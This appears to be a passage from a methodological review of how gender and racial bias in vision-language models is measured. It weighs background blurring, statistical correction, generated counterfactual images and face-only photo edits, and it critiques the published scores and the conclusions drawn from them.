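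| Qwen2-VL on PHASE | +3.82 | +4.92 | 1.10 | 29% |

Qwen2-VL's gap changed five times as much as EAGLE's in absolute terms, but less in relative terms. Hirota and colleagues left out original gaps below half a point, for which the percentages would be even less stable. The scores also combine 81 questions about traits, skills and occupations, so gaps favouring men can cancel out gaps favouring women. A model with large but opposite gaps could score near zero, and a slight shift would then produce a very large percentage change.

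Small differences between scores also make the ranking of models unstable. On FACET, covering objects moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased of five assistants. The three lowest scores had been 0.65, 0.68 and 0.72 points, so a small change could reorder them.

### Does the alteration itself change the model's behaviour?

A blurred background makes a snapshot look like a professional portrait, and few ordinary photographs contain black rectangles. A model might respond to either change even if backgrounds and objects had nothing to do with gender. Hirota and colleagues use brightness as a comparison, since it barely predicts gender in three of the collections and has little effect on the scores. But a brightness shift of 10 steps out of 255 is hardly visible, while blurring removes most of the detail in a background. A fairer comparison would cover random patches of the same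 size as the objects.

Their mathematical argument has a related weakness, because it assumes that altering the photographs leaves the overall mix of backgrounds unchanged. That would be true if they swapped backgrounds between photographs at random, but blurring produces backgrounds that were never in the collection.

Some evidence still suggests that a feature's link with gender affects how much altering it changes the scores. PHASE is the only collection where brightness predicts gender reasonably well, and changing the brightness there moved the CLIP-type models' scores most, by up to 13%. Across all the alterations, the better a feature predicted gender, the more the scores tended to change, with a correlation of 0.54 for CLIP-type models and 0.31 for assistants.

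The direction of the changes is more informative than their size. For the five CLIP-type models on four collections, covering 10% of the objects lowered the average skew in all 20 cases, while weak background blur raised it in all 20. If the backgrounds had produced the skew, blurring them should have reduced it. Perhaps the person has more influence on a model's output when the background is less detailed. These results suggest that the scores reflect a response to the person as well as to spurious features, and that detailed backgrounds partly hide the response to the person. Hirota and colleagues conclude instead that the benchmarks reflect spurious features "rather than" gender bias.

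Since no one can remove every gender-related cue, they recommend reporting a model's sensitivity alongside its bias. In their example, a model with a gap of 5 points and a sensitivity of 10% is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a gap of 3 points and a sensitivity of 50%. But the first model's gap would range from 4.5 to 5.5 points and the second's from 1.5 to 4.5, so the second's would never be larger. They also suggest a combined score, bias × (1 + αΔ), where Δ is the sensitivity as a fraction and α is a weight the tester chooses. This score favours the first model only if α is greater than 2. Publishing the scores in points before and after each alteration would be simpler and would avoid dividing by tiny numbers.

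### Comparing like with like

A tester can instead correct for the surroundings statistically. Wang and colleagues did this for machine-written captions of COCO photographs. For each of the 500 most common kinds of object, they tried to predict whether the caption would mention it when it was in the picture, taking into account the sizes and positions of all 500 kinds. They then checked whether the person's gender or skin tone still made a difference.

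Gender made a significant difference for 23 kinds of object and skin tone for 20. For example, captions mentioned ties less often for women. But 500 tests at the 5% level would produce about 25 false alarms, so these totals alone are not evidence of bias. The researchers ran fewer than 500 tests because they skipped objects with too little data. The method also can't correct for anything unlabelled, such as the style of a room.

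Counterfactual images deal with this by showing every group in the same scene. Fraser and Kiritchenko used the image generator Midjourney to make one picture of each scene and then vary the person. Besides the scenes that could suggest a crime, they made 20 in which the person's job was ambiguous and 20 of everyday life. All four assistants chose the male-dominated job more often for men, and tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses. Three of the four assigned white people higher social status than Black people, though the difference was significant for only two.

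Small differences in the backgrounds remained. Fraser and Kiritchenko argue that if such details make a model more biased, that is also a problem. This is reasonable from a user's point of view, but each scene has only one picture per group, so the effect of an accidental detail can be mistaken for a response to the group. Several versions of each picture would help separate the two.

Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) made far more pictures for *SocialCounterfactuals*. They used Stable Diffusion and reused part of its internal layout so that "an Asian female doctor" and "a Black male doctor" appear in nearly the same scene. They generated 5.4 million images and kept 170,832, in sets that cover combinations of race, gender and physical characteristics. In a sample of the race and gender sets, 97.5% of the images matched their captions.

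CLIP did much of the filtering, which is a problem when CLIP is also one of the models tested. The filter dropped sets in which CLIP didn't recognise enough of the intended attributes, so the remaining faces may be the ones CLIP scores as most typical of each group.

The skew scores are also hard to interpret because there are two possible baselines. For each occupation, Howard and colleagues took the 12 images that best matched a neutral prompt and compared 12 combinations of race and gender. On the occupations they later held back for testing, CLIP had an average MaxSkew of 1.02 and another model, ALIP, had 1.40. Choosing 12 images at random would give about 1.0, while a model that responded only to the scene could return one complete set, with an image for each combination, and score zero. CLIP's score alone therefore doesn't show how strongly it responds to race and gender, although ALIP's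 is well above both baselines.

Generated pictures of people may also differ from real photographs in ways that affect a model's output. There is some evidence that the results carry over to real photographs. After Howard and colleagues trained CLIP further on their generated images to reduce its bias, its skew on the photographs in PATA fell from 0.323 to 0.283.

### Changing only the face in a real photograph

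Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined real scenes with controlled faces in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. They chose eight photographs for each of six occupations: chief executive, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. They then used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to produce ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, giving 480 images. They instructed the editor to keep the clothes, pose, expression, apparent age, lighting and background the same.

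The researchers gave the images to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2 in three kinds of task.

**Comparing two faces.** Researchers showed each model two versions of a photograph and asked who seemed to earn more, who seemed better educated, or whom it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. They showed each pair in both orders and kept only the answers that stayed the same. Models tended to choose men for income and women for comfort. For income, they often chose white men over other groups and usually chose other groups over Black women. Gemini chose the same group more than 90% of the time in 79% of the group pairings for income, but in only 3% for comfort.

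These differences are very large, but the prompt instructed the model to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if the judgements reflected stereotypes. A model that has only learned a stereotype would give the same answers as one that applies it without being prompted to.

Each model chose a salary band or level of education for a single person, without being told to imitate society. The models generally chose higher salaries for men and for White people, while the results for education varied between models. DeepSeek kept repeating the same answer, so its results are not very informative. To check how much these gaps depended on the choice of photographs, Chen and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 48 originals. Across the eight combinations of four models and two questions, the 95% interval excluded zero only once for the gender gap and four times for the race gap.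 The gaps mostly kept the same direction when they removed any one photograph, so the intervals may include zero because there were too few photographs, not because there was no effect.

**Recommending a salary.** The model received a photograph, a job title and a short biography, and recommended a salary in dollars. Every face appeared with all 50 biographies for its occupation, making 24,000 combinations. The largest gaps were for chief executives. With all occupations combined, Llama's recommendations differed significantly by race, while GPT-5's and Gemini's showed no significant effect of race or gender. Of GPT-5's 18 tests within single occupations, one was significant, about as many as expected by chance. Chen and colleagues point out that effects in opposite directions can cancel out and that a few extreme salaries make the tests less sensitive. Even so, the evidence for a real effect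 on salaries is much stronger for Llama than for GPT-5.

They also compared Gemini's answers on the edited faces with its answers on the ordinary photographs in VisBias, an earlier test. Their measure is 0 when a group gets the same mix of answers as everyone else. For salaries, the ordinary photographs gave a higher value for every group (for Middle Eastern people, 25.8 compared with 2.1 on the edited faces). But for education, the edited faces gave higher values for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people. Uncontrolled surroundings can therefore hide a difference as well as exaggerate one, as with the two invented models.

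### Does the editor add its own stereotypes?

Image-editing models can make changes that the user didn't request. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found lighter skin in 62 to 71% of edited portraits, depending on the model. The models lightened the skin of 72 to 75% of the Indian and Black people, compared with 44% of the White people. They also changed the apparent race of 14% of the Indian people, compared with 1% of the White people. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026), most models carried out the requested edits about equally well for different groups, but they made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men.

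Unequal editing of this kind would undermine a comparison between groups, because a model might respond to smoother skin or an odd expression instead of race. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk by testing only edited versions, so no group had the advantage of an untouched photograph. They also ran several checks:

- **Changes outside the face.** The average difference from pixel to pixel was about six times as large inside the face as outside it.
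- **Expression.** About 12% of the images had a different expression from most versions of the same photograph. Leaving these out hardly changed the pattern of answers about asking for directions.
- **Mismatched bodies.** A woman's face on a man's body might look strange. The gender gap in salary bands was 0.148 for such images and 0.112 for matching ones, so mismatches may add to the gap but don't explain most of it.

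The check with a different editor, OpenAI's gpt-5-image, was less reassuring. Chen and colleagues edited 12 of the photographs again and repeated the questions about salary and education. In 5 of 12 comparisons, the gap ran in the same direction with both editors only half the time, about what chance would produce. Each comparison covered just six occupations, so this could be noise, but a gap found with one editor still needs confirming with another.

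Even a perfect image editor would not fully solve the problem, because it isn't clear what "changing only gender" means. Hair, clothes, make-up and build all help people judge a stranger's gender. If the editor leaves them alone, the picture may show an unusual combination, and if it alters them, it changes more than the face. The same applies to race. Fraser and Kiritchenko acknowledge that asking a generator for "a Black woman" replaces a social category with a few stereotypical visual cues. A face-only test measures the response to such facial cues, which is narrower than the effect of being a woman or Black.

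### Should the surroundings stay in the test?

Some researchers think a test should also measure the effect of a person's surroundings. Hirota and colleagues regard background effects as a distortion, but in 2025 they tested whole photographs because models in use are given pictures of people in context. The earlier study on which they based their questions had used photographs cropped to the person. If women send an assistant more pictures taken in kitchens, and it therefore suggests kitchen work to more women, the suggestions are unequal even though the kitchens caused them, and a face-only test would miss this.

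Whether a model should use the surroundings depends on the question. A kitchen is good evidence of what someone is doing, some evidence of their job, and no evidence of whether they are selfish. Models seem to rely on context. When Chen and colleagues asked for a brief reason with each answer, 57% of the reasons for answers about salary and 65% of those about education mentioned contextual cues. These reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

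To limit the problem, the newer test that presents a photograph as the user's own relies on close-up faces and a task unrelated to the picture. As a check, Hirota and colleagues compared stories written for close-ups with stories written for ordinary photographs. The vocabulary differed less between the two sets than it did when the model had to describe the pictures. This is expected, because a description has to mention the background and a story about an imaginary person doesn't. The comparison doesn't establish that the background has no effect on which jobs men and women get in the stories.

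The designs answer different questions, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong:

| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Whole photographs | How differently does the model treat the men and women in this collection? |
| Blurred backgrounds or covered objects | How much does that difference depend on the surroundings? |
| Statistical correction | Does a difference remain between pictures with similar objects? |
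| Generated counterfactual images | Does a person's apparent group change the answer in scenes a generator can draw? |
| Face-only edits | Does the face alone change the answer? |

A result from whole photographs also depends on how often men and women appear in each setting. Model B, which favoured men in both rooms, showed no gap when 80% of the women and 20% of the men were in kitchens. If a product's users sent pictures in which each sex was split equally between kitchens and offices, the model would answer "yes" for 65% of the men and 35% of the women. A developer who wants a realistic test therefore needs photographs like those its users send, since a collection from Flickr may have a very different mix of people and settings. Editing the faces in those photographs would show how much of any gap comes from the face.
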